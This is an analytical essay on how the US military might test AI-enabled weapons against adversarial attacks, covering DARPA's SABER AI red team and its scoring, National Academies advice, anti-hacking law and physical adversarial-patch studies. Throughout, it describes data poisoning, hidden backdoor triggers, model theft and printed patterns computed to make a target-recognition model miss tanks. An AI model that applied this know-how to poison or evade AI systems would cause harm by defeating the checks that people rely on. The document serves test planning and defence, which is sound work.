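An operational test agency can buy camouflage nets and rubber tanks without knowing how the munition recognises targets. But a capable enemy might use a stolen copy of the munition's model to design patterns that fool it. If the testers' patterns are worse than the enemy's, the munition will look better in tests than it is. Critics made the same objection to missile defence tests that used a single balloon as a decoy.

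The Pentagon's rules should give testers a way round this. DoD says contracts must let them obtain records of the data used to train AI algorithms, the methods and metrics for testing the AI components, and the results of evaluations of the algorithms. With the trained parameters, which the AI manual tells test organisations to seek, testers could make the enemy's knowledge of the model another factor in the test. They would fly the munition against one pattern computed from the real model and another computed from an imitation. The difference in results would show the commander how much less effective the munition would be if an enemy stole the model.

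Testers with access to an AI system also need people who can exploit that access. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023), a set of slides from October 2023, listed "new requirements for AI red teams" as a research priority for the Director's office, in the same line as cyber testing. It also named "Adversarial AI" as a pilot case. The slides describe plans and don't settle where such teams should belong, but they suggest that the office saw a need for expertise beyond what operational testers already had. Effectiveness testers would need these experts too, though they could borrow them, as flare testers do.

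### Flaws that wait for a trigger

The most serious objection is that operational tests can miss hidden poisoning. A test would find the white-triangle backdoor only by luck, and flying six hundred attacks on unmarked tanks instead of sixty would not make finding it more likely.

Supporters can reply that no test covers every surprise, and that testers didn't always know what enemy flares would look like either. The comparison is limited, because the enemy has to discover a missile's weakness against flares, whereas he builds a backdoor himself, knows exactly how to use it and can keep it secret until the war starts. Supporters would do better to concede the point and leave the search for triggers to the people who control the training data. They could then no longer claim to cover every failure "whatever the cause", since a field test measures the effect of a cause only when the cause is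 present.

Cruder poisoning is easier to catch. Suppose the agent's labels make the model miss every tank of one type, while it misses one in ten of the others. Three attacks on that type would produce three misses, which an unpoisoned model would produce only once in a thousand times. To detect this, testers have to include the tank type in the test plan and report its results separately. If they report only an overall hit rate, three extra misses could look like chance.

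### The five attacks as effectiveness tests

Testing the decoy requires the fewest changes to current practice. Observers would count the munitions used on balloons. If the munition sends pictures back, they could also record whether the crew spots the decoys and calls off the attack, which a bench test of the model would not show.

For the false navigation signal, the operational test agency would borrow the specialists' transmitter but observe the whole mission, including how long the crew took to realise something was wrong.

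Testing the altered model file requires a cyber red team. If good security keeps the team out of the laptop, the exercise shows that the laptop is secure but not what a bad file would do to the mission. Testers could then use a white card, as Gilmore's rules allow, and load a harmful file themselves to see whether the crew notices the misses and restores the old version. Whether the test reveals the effect of the mislabelled images depends on the range of vehicles it includes, and it would probably miss any backdoor.

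Once specialists have made the printed pattern, it fits the effectiveness position well. The opposing force would put uncovered, netted and patterned tanks in the same field, and the crew would attack without knowing which was which. The difficulty is timing, because operational tests usually come late, when changing the design is expensive. No operational test agency could bring the crew, the tanks and the munitions back to the range every time engineers retrained the model.

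## The case for a separate kind of test for attacks on AI

Each community that might test the printed pattern would have to borrow people to do it properly. Cyber red teams know networks, but few of their members have trained a model. Electronic warfare specialists can feed a sensor a false signal, but they will probably never see the contractor's training images. An operational test agency can supply the tanks, crew and range, but it seldom attacks models itself. People who want a separate kind of test conclude that the Pentagon should put these skills into one team with its own methods and its own place in the test plan. They add that testers should combine methods because an enemy will do the same.

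An invented example shows what separate teams could miss. A cyber team breaks into the contractor's network, copies the munition's model, and reports a stolen file that had no effect on the mission. Another team, which never sees the file, designs a pattern against an imitation model and cuts the munition's hit rate from nine in ten to seven in ten. An enemy who did both would compute the pattern from the stolen model and cut the hit rate to four in ten. Both teams' reports are accurate, but neither includes the four-in-ten figure, which the commander needs.

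A good test director could avoid this by making the teams share what they find. But someone who understands both jobs would still have to realise that the stolen file is worth passing on.

### The red team DARPA wants to build

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, is funding an attempt to build such a team. Its 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes an "AI red team" that would attack complete vehicles and drones in realistic conditions and measure the effect on their missions.

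DARPA notes that most earlier researchers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and direct control over the data it received. An enemy on a battlefield would seldom have either, so DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can do. The web page for DARPA's *SABER* program states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it also means nobody yet knows whether the threat is large enough to need its own kind of test.

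The team is meant to mix four kinds of technique. Physical techniques change the scene, for instance with printed objects. Adversarial AI techniques identify what will mislead a model. Cyber techniques get into databases, sensors and model files, and electronic warfare techniques corrupt what the sensors receive. Several contractors develop the techniques and another combines them into one toolkit. A government team, drawn from organisations such as national laboratories and federally funded research centres, uses the toolkit in the exercises. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder with only one of these skills could still compete because DARPA would assemble the team from the winners.

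DARPA also defines an attack on AI by which part of the system is harmed, whatever route the attacker takes. An intruder who changes a model's parameters so that a vehicle steers wrongly is within the program's scope, but one who takes over the steering directly is not. One bidder asked about attacks that pass through an AI model to damage ordinary software further along. DARPA replied "Don't care about creating cyber effects," though it would accept cyber methods of harming the AI.

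In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, program manager Nathaniel Bastian (2025), an Army lieutenant colonel, compared the Pentagon's phases of cyber testing with what existed for AI. Cyber testing had six phases, ending with the cooperative and adversarial assessments. AI security had only some early steps, such as thinking about requirements and finding isolated weaknesses. He proposed copying the cyber phases almost name for name, which would give AI its own cooperative and adversarial assessments.

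SABER covers two exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle as it travels across country to a set point. In the other, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Both exercises measure what the machine achieves, which is close to what an operational test agency would record. Speed is a crude measure for the vehicle, though, because an attack that delays it by ten minutes matters less than one that makes it drive into a river.

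The red team gets no passwords or model parameters in advance, according to the call for proposals. DARPA later told bidders that the experiments would also compare levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. That comparison would help each program decide how much the simulated enemy should know, which the 2024 manuals leave up to the program.

### How DARPA scores the red team

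DARPA's main measure of success is a score for the red team:

effectiveness = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a more damaging attack gives a lower *P*. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between zero and one. The weights *w* add up to one and reflect how much each element matters in a given exercise. A quick, cheap and damaging attack makes the denominator small and the score high.

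For the example munition, a pattern that cuts the hit rate from nine in ten to four in ten gives a *P* of 0.44. If time and cost both score 0.5 and the three weights are equal, the red team scores about 2.1. DARPA wants each exercise to end with a score 40% above its starting point, which here would be about 2.9. The team could reach that score by cutting the time and cost scores to about 0.29 each, without making the attack more damaging. Rewarding this is sensible because an enemy is more likely to use an attack he can afford. But a commander who saw only the score would not know that the munition still hit four tanks in ten.

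Bastian proposed the reciprocal of this score as a rough measure of the risk to the system. The reciprocal falls as attacks become cheaper, faster and more damaging, so a low number would mean a high risk. Readers of a test report could easily assume the opposite.

The score also can't settle the main argument for a separate team, which is that one mixed team finds more than a cyber team, an electronic warfare team and an operational test agency that share their results. The first experiment in each exercise sets a baseline with existing tools, and the later ones use the new toolkit. The program therefore compares the mixed team with its own earlier performance, when its members also had less practice. A 40% improvement would show that the toolkit and the practice helped, but DARPA would need to run the other three groups against the same vehicle to find out whether the mixed team finds more.

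### The timetable and what is public

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the contracts came later. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* lists BAE Systems' contract as running from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028 and worth up to $3.9 million, after a competition that drew 51 bids. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4.7 million the same month, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract on May 4, 2026, to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The contracts are small, and HigherGov estimates that the first two support about nine and 11 full-time employees, respectively.

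If the program's clock started with BAE's contract, DARPA's timetable gives these dates:

| Stage | Program months | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | February to May 2026 |
| Ground vehicle exercise | 5–13 | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Drone exercise | 14–22 | March to November 2027 |
| Final reports and handover | 23–24 | December 2027 to January 2028 |

Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team could therefore have completed the baseline and one further experiment on the ground vehicle by October 2026. The public announcements describe only plans and contracts, but participants need a secret clearance and DARPA has to approve anything they publish, so the lack of public results isn't a sign of failure. The program may change how the Pentagon tests weapons even if outsiders never see a hit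 rate.

### The National Academies' advice to the Air Force

An Air Force intelligence officer had noticed the missing team several years earlier. Defense One (2021) reported that Rena DeHenre, back from a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had asked which organisation she could join to defend the service's algorithms and was told that none existed. She then published an article calling for an AI red team.

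The department later commissioned *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The study found that Air Force testing of AI relied largely on improvised, one-off procedures. The study committee wanted a general or senior civilian to lead AI testing, with authority across the department. The Air Force already had a chief of AI test and operations, but its members thought the post lacked the power to make the changes the committee wanted.

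The chapter on attacks in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) only partly supports a separate kind of test. The committee judged that the most likely risks come through cyber access to the data, the model or the software, so it recommended adding attacks on the AI component to ordinary cyber testing. It also called strong cyber defence the first line of protection. But it recognised that an enemy could still use camouflage, concealment or deception against a well-defended system, and it cited this, along with backdoors, as the reason the Air Force needs red-teaming.

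In the committee's scheme, red teams discover new kinds of attack, and testers then check whether a system withstands them. Engineers can also use the discoveries to retrain the model. The committee expected red teams and testers to work very closely together, and it objected to dividing AI testing into separate developmental and operational phases. A separate team fits this advice fairly well, and better than a separate category of test with its own phases and reports would.

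The Pentagon has since taken two department-wide steps in the same direction. The Director's office made poisoning and evasion part of live fire testing in December 2024, and DARPA opened SABER three months later.

Other work on AI red teams has focused on language models. In January 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon, reported on a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts identified more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases in chatbots meant for military medicine. Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was also working mainly on generative AI, not on the older kinds of machine learning that the military builds into battlefield systems. The office's role may widen when its chief sets up the assessment team that Congress ordered.

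The National Security Agency (NSA) opened an AI Security Center in 2023. In April 2024 the center and allied agencies issued guidance on how organisations should protect AI systems built by others, which is closer to the cyber position than to a separate test. The NSA already certifies cyber red teams, so it would be an obvious candidate to certify AI red teams. SIGNAL Media also lists it among SABER's partners.

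### A new boundary

Critics of a separate test expect it to be cut off from cyber testing. Under DARPA's rule, the AI red team covers an intruder who uses the maintenance laptop to alter the munition's model file, while the cyber red team covers one who uses it to alter the code that moves the fins. Either both teams would have to break into the same laptop, and the program would pay twice, or each team might assume that the other had checked it. The National Academies committee warned that ordinary threats to software, networks and suppliers often matter more than the new attacks on AI. A program that spent its money on an AI red team could neglect those ordinary threats.

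Another worry is getting information from the developers. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), one of whom worked in the Director's office, argue that many methods for testing machine learning don't suit Pentagon programs, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A specialist team outside both organisations would have to negotiate again for the training data and parameters.

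Supporters can answer that a specialist team doesn't have to work alone. The Center for Countermeasures already acts as a supplier to other testers. SABER also works closely with developers, who lend their systems to the exercises and receive feedback, though improving their defences is outside the program's scope. This answer works if the AI red team is a supplier to other tests. It is weaker if the team has its own phases, budget and report, because each gives other testers a reason to leave AI to it.

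### Who would insist on the test

A program manager short of money will look first to cut tests that no organisation requires. Attacks on AI now come under live fire testing, which a program can't skip without a waiver. If the Pentagon moved them to a new category before writing rules for it, the manager could drop the tests without asking anyone. Bastian himself said in March 2025 that no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and that the department had no test site for attacks that combine cyber, physical and digital methods.

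SABER won't fill that gap by itself, because DARPA does research and doesn't test weapons for the programs that buy them. When asked who would take over the results, DARPA named the Director's office, an Army office for simulation and training, and US Cyber Command, and said the list was incomplete. These organisations already represent different views on where attacks on AI belong. If each adopts the part of the toolkit it understands, the combined team could break up soon after the program ends.

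Supporters can point out that cyber testing also needed someone to insist on it, as Gilmore did in a 2014 memorandum. A similar memorandum could require tests of attacks on AI once SABER has produced a method good enough to use. But the Director's office would have to write and enforce it with the much smaller staff left after Hegseth's 2025 cuts.

### Rules without a team

Another objection is that the 2024 manuals already bring these attacks together, so a new category would duplicate them. However, the AI manual doesn't say who should carry out the attacks or how good they must be. It had been in force for three months when Bastian told bidders that no assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems existed. He may have been overstating the problem to attract proposals, but his statement is compatible with the manual, because an office can require a test before anyone can do it well. Tech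 Briefs' *Meet SABER*, a video about the program, compares the planned team to the cyber red teams that already exist in industry and the Defense Department. Those teams also work inside a larger system of tests.

If the manuals supply the rules and SABER supplies the team, the case for a separate category is weak. An AI red team could attack the munition during live fire or operational testing and report its results in tanks hit. The remaining argument for a separate test would be Bastian's sequence of phases. A cooperative assessment for AI would give specialists the developer's help and time to search for weaknesses before the adversarial event. The manuals allow this but don't lay it out step by step. Such an assessment could be worth having even if the final verdict still came from the existing tests.

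### The five attacks as AI red team tests

DARPA's rule clearly covers the altered model file. The team's cyber members would try to reach the maintenance laptop, and its machine learning members would judge whether the maintainers' checks could distinguish an altered model from an approved one. Ordinary cyber testers could do most of this, so the gain is modest.

A mixed team could follow an attack that uses mislabelled images from the contractor's image store to the range. SABER includes a working system for retraining models, and DARPA told bidders that it would test poisoned data, though it didn't guarantee that the developers would train on any particular batch. The hidden white triangle remains very hard to find. The National Academies committee considered it impossible in practice to test every trigger, and suggested that testers plant a backdoor and see whether the system that monitors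 the model detects it. For the example munition, the monitor would have little data, because each munition flies once and may send nothing back.

The false navigation signal would probably fall outside the new category because it doesn't act on the munition's AI model. A commander would find that exclusion strange, particularly if the enemy used the signal to make the munition approach from an angle where the printed pattern worked best. In that case, the team could include the signal as one step in an attack on the model.

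The inflated tank counts under DARPA's definition, which covers anything that lets an enemy manipulate the output of an AI-enabled system. Bastian also included a decoy and camouflage in his sketch of attacks on a target-recognition system. But using experts with secret clearances to set up an inflatable decoy is needlessly expensive.

A separate team is most useful for testing the printed-pattern attack. Its members could try to steal the model, compute a pattern from whatever they obtained, print it and take it to the range. The toolkit could also help when engineers retrain the munition's model. Bastian's long-term goal is software that takes information about a system and recommends the attacks most likely to work against it. If that succeeds, testers could run the recommended attacks on a laboratory bench after each change to the model, and send the munition back to the range only when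 the results got worse. They would first have to show that a bad result on the bench predicts a miss in the field.

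## Whether fooling a sensor counts as attacking a computer

Supporters of the four positions first disagree about whether an enemy can attack a computer without getting into it. All agree that an intruder who alters the munition's model file has attacked a computer. Enemy troops who throw a printed sheet over a tank don't touch any computer, but they make the munition's computer produce the output they want. Supporters of the cyber position count that as a loss of integrity.

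### Three official definitions

The Department of Defense defines the relevant terms in the glossary of its 2024 survivability manual. It is still in use, since DoW's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction that took effect on July 15, requires people who test American cyber weapons to follow the manual.

- A **cyberspace attack** is an action taken in cyberspace that noticeably degrades, disrupts or destroys something there, or a manipulation that leads to such effects in the physical world. Cyberspace includes networks, computers, their data, and "embedded processors and controllers", so the munition's onboard computer is part of it.
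- **Cybersecurity** means protecting and restoring computers, communications and the information in them, and preventing damage to them. Besides confidentiality, integrity and availability, its aims are authentication and nonrepudiation (proof of who did what).
- An **electromagnetic attack** means much the same as in the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, the hostile use of electromagnetic energy to weaken an enemy.

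Cybersecurity is a form of protection, so the table asks whether each attack does the kind of harm that cybersecurity exists to prevent.

| Attack | Cyberspace attack? | Harm that cybersecurity covers? | Electromagnetic attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | Yes. The agent changes data on a computer, and munitions later miss tanks. | Yes. False labels damage the integrity of stored information. | No. He directs no energy at the munition. |
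| Altered model file | Yes. The intruder changes a file, and the munition fails in flight. | Yes. The file has lost its integrity. | No. The file arrives by cable. |
| False navigation signal | Unclear. The receiver's processor is in cyberspace, but the enemy acts on it by radio from outside. | Yes. The receiver accepts a signal without authenticating the sender. | Yes. The enemy transmits energy to mislead the munition. |
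| Decoy tank | No. The enemy acts in a field, and the model reports what the object looks like. | No. No data changes, and the processor works as its makers intended. | Unclear. The decoy has no transmitter, but it reflects light into the camera. |
| Printed pattern | Unclear. The enemy acts in a field, but he manipulates an embedded processor. | Unclear. No stored data changes, but the model gives the enemy's preferred answer. | Unclear. The sheet emits no energy, but it alters the light that reaches the camera. |

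The printed pattern is the only case without a clear answer in any column. On a strict reading, all three answers are no, because the enemy doesn't break into anything, damage any data or transmit anything. On a broad reading, all three are yes, because the pattern makes a processor miscalculate, the munition flies past the tank, and the attack works by means of light.

The strict reading of "cyberspace attack" is more natural, because the definition requires an action taken *in* cyberspace. Someone who breaks a house's window by throwing a stone from the street hasn't acted inside the house. A defender of the generous reading can answer that a pattern's only purpose is to affect a calculation inside a processor, so the calculation is part of the action. That is a fair point, but it would again count much ordinary camouflage as a cyberspace attack.

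The firm "no" for the decoy can also be challenged. It assumes the makers wanted the model to report things that look like tanks, as a balloon decoy does. If the program's requirements said the munition must ignore decoys, an engineer could call the same mistake a malfunction, and the decoy case would be as unclear as the pattern case.

### Tricking and hacking in American law

Lawyers have a similar problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American anti-hacking law. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, legal scholars and computer security researchers at the University of Washington applied the act to attacks on machine learning (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). Some of them had shown that altered road signs could fool the kind of model a driverless car might use.

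The act punishes people who enter a protected computer without permission or exceed the permission they have. It also punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Protected computers include those the government uses, so the munition's processor would probably qualify. Courts applying the act have had to decide what it means to attack a computer, and weapons testers face the same question.

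In the group's invented case closest to the printed pattern, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limit signs. One car misses a stop sign and someone is hurt. Calo and colleagues argue that the founder could be guilty, because the sign transmits information to the car and the result endangers the public. If he had caused the same crash by breaking into the car and changing its software, the act would almost certainly apply.

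They think the opposite argument may be equally strong, because the founder did not bypass any security measure, the car's camera is supposed to look at signs, and it "feels like a stretch" to treat stickers as a transmission comparable to a flood of network traffic.

Earlier cases support both sides. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court applied the act to a man who jammed the radio system that a police department and an emergency call centre relied on. In another case, an appeals court accepted that people could damage a company's systems by flooding it with phone calls and emails, although anyone can phone or email a company. In *United States v. Kane*, however, a gambler had found a sequence of buttons that made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but declined to apply the act because he had not circumvented any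 security. The decision is unpublished, so it has limited weight as precedent.

Mitra's jamming resembles the false navigation signal, and Kane's button presses resemble the printed pattern. Kane gave a machine inputs it was built to accept, and it did something its makers never wanted. This comparison supports keeping the pattern out of cyber testing. But Kane did not need to obtain the machine's software, while an enemy who first steals the munition's model has done what any court would recognise as hacking.

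The same distinction applies to data poisoning. In another invented case, a lender asks internet users to rate behaviour as risky or cautious, and teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures marked as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. If the group had got past a security measure and changed the ratings directly, the act would apply. But the teenagers used a form that the lender had offered to everyone, and the law might see them as players in a badly designed game. The agent in the munition contractor's office is in a weaker legal position, because the contractor gave him access so that he would label pictures correctly.

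Calo and colleagues worried that a court that convicted the founder would struggle to acquit someone who wore makeup to defeat an airport's face recognition cameras. They also worried that a broad reading would deter researchers who test systems for weaknesses, since the act has no exemption for research. But if tricking is not hacking, companies might have no legal duty to make their products hard to trick. They recommended clarifying the act, protecting research and giving companies a reason to build more resilient systems. They suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could treat poor resilience as its own category of unfairness without deciding whether tricking is hacking.

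Ryan Calo, the law professor in the group, later distinguished more firmly between hacking a system and tricking it. His co-author Tadayoshi Kohno had encoded an attack on a DNA sequencing machine in DNA itself. According to *A legal question for the AI age*, a press item from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Calo thought this still fitted the 1980s idea of hacking, while tricking a system seemed "like a paradigm shift". The example is useful for weapons testers because the attack arrived as a physical sample and still compromised the computer, which shows that an attack can come through a sensor and be hacking in the old sense.

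### Extending cybersecurity to cover tricks

Five years later, a larger group asked whether existing cybersecurity practice could handle attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop held in July 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The contributors included security specialists, lawyers and the chief of test and evaluation in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

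They found four differences between weaknesses in AI and weaknesses in ordinary software. Two also appear in the case for cyber testing: an AI weakness may be impossible to repair, and it may vanish when the developer updates the model. Third, an AI weakness comes from the training data and the training method together, so developers often can't predict it before they finish training. Fourth, people often disagree about whether something is a weakness. A person who wears sunglasses makes face recognition harder, but it isn't obvious that this is an attack.

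Musser and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these differences didn't justify a separate set of processes. They recommended that organisations extend existing ones, including vulnerability databases and severity scores, but warned against handing the work to existing security teams without more training and resources. Little experience supported the recommendation, since as of September 2022 they knew of only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database about a machine learning model, the Proofpoint email filter.

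They define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and add that the main system for cataloguing vulnerabilities generally leaves it to a product's owner to decide what counts as one. The munition's program could therefore write a policy that enemy patterns must not be able to control the model's answer, and the printed pattern would then expose a vulnerability. Without such a policy, the program could call the same miss ordinary poor performance. This flexibility lets a program either include the pattern in cyber testing or leave it out.

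Musser and colleagues agreed that many attacks on AI need no unauthorised access, but noted that the act's damage provision is broader, covering any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Unlike Calo's group, they advised against changing the law. They argued that a new crime of "AI hacking" could easily cover too much, that other laws probably already prohibit malicious attacks, and that the courts could settle the remaining questions. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, lists evasion and data poisoning under cybersecurity in Article 15.

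A test organisation should worry less than a court about defining an attack on a computer too broadly, because no one faces criminal punishment when a cyber team tests a harmless disguise. The risk for testers is that the wrong people run the test, so the advice on training is more relevant to them than the advice on legislation.

### A theft, a calculation and a painted tank

An enemy who steals the model before making a pattern, as in the case for a separate test, takes three steps:

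1. Hackers break into the contractor's network and copy the munition's model.
2. An engineer uses the copy, on his own computer, to compute a pattern that lowers the score for "tank".
3. Troops paint the pattern on a tank, and the munition flies past.

Stealing the model lets the attacker design patterns on it directly instead of on an imitation. Calo and colleagues note that inputs which carry over from one model to another generally need larger distortions. The tank crew can accept a garish pattern, but one made for the real model should still be more reliable after paint, dust and distance have weakened it.

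Under these definitions, the theft breaches confidentiality, so it is a cybersecurity matter, but it isn't a cyberspace attack because the contractor still has the model and copying it has degraded nothing. The calculation involves no American computer. The three questions that were unclear for the printed sheet are also unclear for the painted tank. None of the three steps is clearly an attack under the Department of Defense's definition, but together they defeat the munition.

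A cyber red team could detect the weakness that allows the theft if its task includes the contractor's network. The Department of Defense tells risk assessors to consider theft of data about a weapon and to monitor breaches at defence contractors. It also suggests that contracts give testers physical access to relevant facilities. Electronic warfare testers would encounter only the painted tank, as would an operational test agency that bought its patterns ready-made. An ordinary test would include the engineer's calculation only if a member of the test team did it.

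The written rules for live fire testing come closest to requiring the combined attack, because the AI manual requires testers to include both extraction and evasion. But a team could meet that requirement by copying one model and fooling another. The survivability manual allows coordinated attacks in cooperative and adversarial tests, but it also allows separate plans and planning groups for cyber and electromagnetic threats, so the model theft and the pattern could still be tested separately.

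The best opening is in the Department of Defense's rules for operational test agencies, under which the agencies will use "known and newly discovered" weaknesses to try to degrade important functions while users carry out their missions. A stolen model is a newly discovered weakness, so an agency could have a machine learning specialist use it to compute a pattern meant to fool the sensor, then test that pattern on the range. The specialist would need time to compute the pattern and prepare the paint, so the red team would have to attempt the theft well before the field test. If the red team failed or ran out of time, the agency could use a white card and give the specialist the model as though the theft had succeeded.

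The cyber and range results can then be combined. In the earlier invented figures, the munition hit four tanks in ten when the enemy had the real model and seven in ten when he had an imitation. If the theft succeeds with probability *q*, the expected number of hits in ten is

4*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 − 3*q*.

If the enemy has a one in three chance of stealing the model, the expected hit rate is six in ten. The cyber team estimates the chance of theft, *q*, and range tests measure the hit rates, which are four in ten if the model is stolen and seven in ten if it isn't. The average can mislead because a single theft affects every munition that carries the model. A commander would face one rate or the other, and should plan for four in ten if he can't rule out the theft.

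### Path, effect or access

Attacks can be sorted by path, by effect or by access. The path is how the attack reaches the weapon, whether by network, cable, radio or light. The effect is what goes wrong with the mission. Access is whether the attacker has to gain the use of one of the defender's computers or change the files on it.

| Attack | By path | By effect on the mission | By access needed |
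|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | Cyber | Effectiveness | Cyber |
| Altered model file | Cyber | Effectiveness | Cyber |
| False navigation signal | Electronic warfare | Effectiveness | Not cyber |
| Decoy tank | Unclear | Effectiveness | Not cyber |
| Printed pattern | Unclear | Effectiveness | Not cyber |
| Stolen model, then painted tank | Cyber, then unclear | Effectiveness | Cyber, then not cyber |

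Classifying attacks by their path works well for cables and radio signals but not for cameras, because doctrine doesn't settle whether all reflected light counts as electronic warfare. Kohno's DNA attack is also hard to classify this way. It arrived in a biological sample, which suggests that a laboratory specialist should test it, but the weakness it exploited was in the computer.

Sorting attacks by their effect leaves no unclear cases, but only because it puts every attack in the same category. That is fine for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't help a program decide whether to look for the weakness in the contractor's network, on the maintenance laptop or in the field.

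Sorting by access leaves the fewest unclear cases of any method that separates the attacks. It assigns the DNA attack to cyber testers, because that attack compromises the sequencing machine, and it assigns every step of the theft to a group of testers. It also fits the reasoning in *Kane*, where the gambler did not have to get past any protection.

The Department of Defense already uses access to plan cyber tests. Testers must try an outsider with no access and, where applicable, an attacker with only logical access and one with both physical and logical access. But these categories describe the access an attacker starts with, which may differ from the access the attack requires. A hacker who starts outside has to get into the system before he can do any damage, while the crew under the printed sheet never has to get in. The list also omits an attacker with only physical access, such as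 enemy troops who find an unexploded munition and want to copy its model.

Sorting attacks by access still leaves some cases unclear. Without entering any computer, an enemy can poison a public image model that the contractor builds on, much as the teenagers filled in the lender's form. Attacks on a weapon that keeps learning in the field are even harder to classify, because an enemy could change its stored model by showing its camera misleading scenes, without ever gaining access to the weapon's computer. The example munition doesn't learn in flight, so it avoids that problem.

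Sorting attacks by access also groups the false navigation signal, the decoy and the printed pattern, although they need very different equipment and skills. A program could sort attacks by access first, then sort those that need no access by path. The false signal would go to electronic warfare testers because it arrives by radio. The decoy and the printed pattern would stay together because both reach the munition as light through its camera.

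## Whether engineered attacks do more than ordinary decoys and camouflage

Assigning decoys and printed patterns to the same team works only if that team can test both properly. An operational test agency can treat a computed pattern as another kind of camouflage if it hides a tank no better than a net does. But if the pattern hides many more tanks than a net, the agency will need someone who can attack AI models.

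Many experiments can't show whether engineered attacks do more than ordinary decoys and camouflage, because they compare a vehicle under a computed pattern with an uncovered one. Some recent studies also test an ordinary sheet of the same size, which separates the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering the vehicle.

### Road signs and the GARD program

The best-known early result comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and others computed an arrangement of black and white stickers meant to work from different distances and angles, and stuck it on a real stop sign. The targeted model gave the wrong answer they had chosen for every picture taken in the laboratory and for 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle.

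Three months later another group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The first group had attacked a classifier, which receives a picture of one thing and names it. A detector also has to find the thing in a wider scene, as the example munition's model must. The two results don't contradict each other, but the reply showed that an attack's success against one kind of model is weak evidence that it will work against another. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which reviews the exchange, adds that attacks that work on digital images often fail on physical objects.

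DARPA (2019) also used the altered stop sign as the motivating example for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a Pentagon program to develop defences that work against more than a few attacks known in advance. Much of what GARD made public is testing tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a test bench for repeating the same attacks against different defences, and a software library of attacks, including evasion, poisoning and extraction. ExecutiveGov reported that the program also used a public set of pictures of printed patches in real scenes.

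GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. According to DefenseScoop (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA said that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and computed noise, and that the Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. Turek was assessing his own agency's program, and even the best available defence may still miss many tanks. GARD's test bench is probably more useful to testers than his claim. They can use it to measure how well a model withstands a known attack, but they need a separate comparison to learn whether that attack works better than a camouflage net.

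### RAND's Jeep

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) asked whether an enemy could use such attacks in a war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with aerial cameras, imaging radar and radio intercepts while the enemy tried to hide it.

For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote site with dense foliage and open desert while a photographer filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed one or more printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They then ran three detection models, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures, on the footage to find the Jeep. The researchers had computed the patches with full knowledge of these models, which is the best case for an attacker.

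Patches pasted into digital pictures cut detection to nearly zero for all three models. On the real Jeep, the patches caused errors at low altitude, such as models reporting two objects instead of one. Above roughly 100 feet the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. But two of the models had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without patches. The flights also compared the patched Jeep with a bare one, so they don't show what a plain sheet would have done.

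They argued that a moving vehicle would be hard to hide even with an excellent patch. If the patch fools the model in 99% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the model will still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, frequently enough to track it. This assumes that frames are independent. Successive frames look almost the same, however, so a pattern that fools the model in one will often fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

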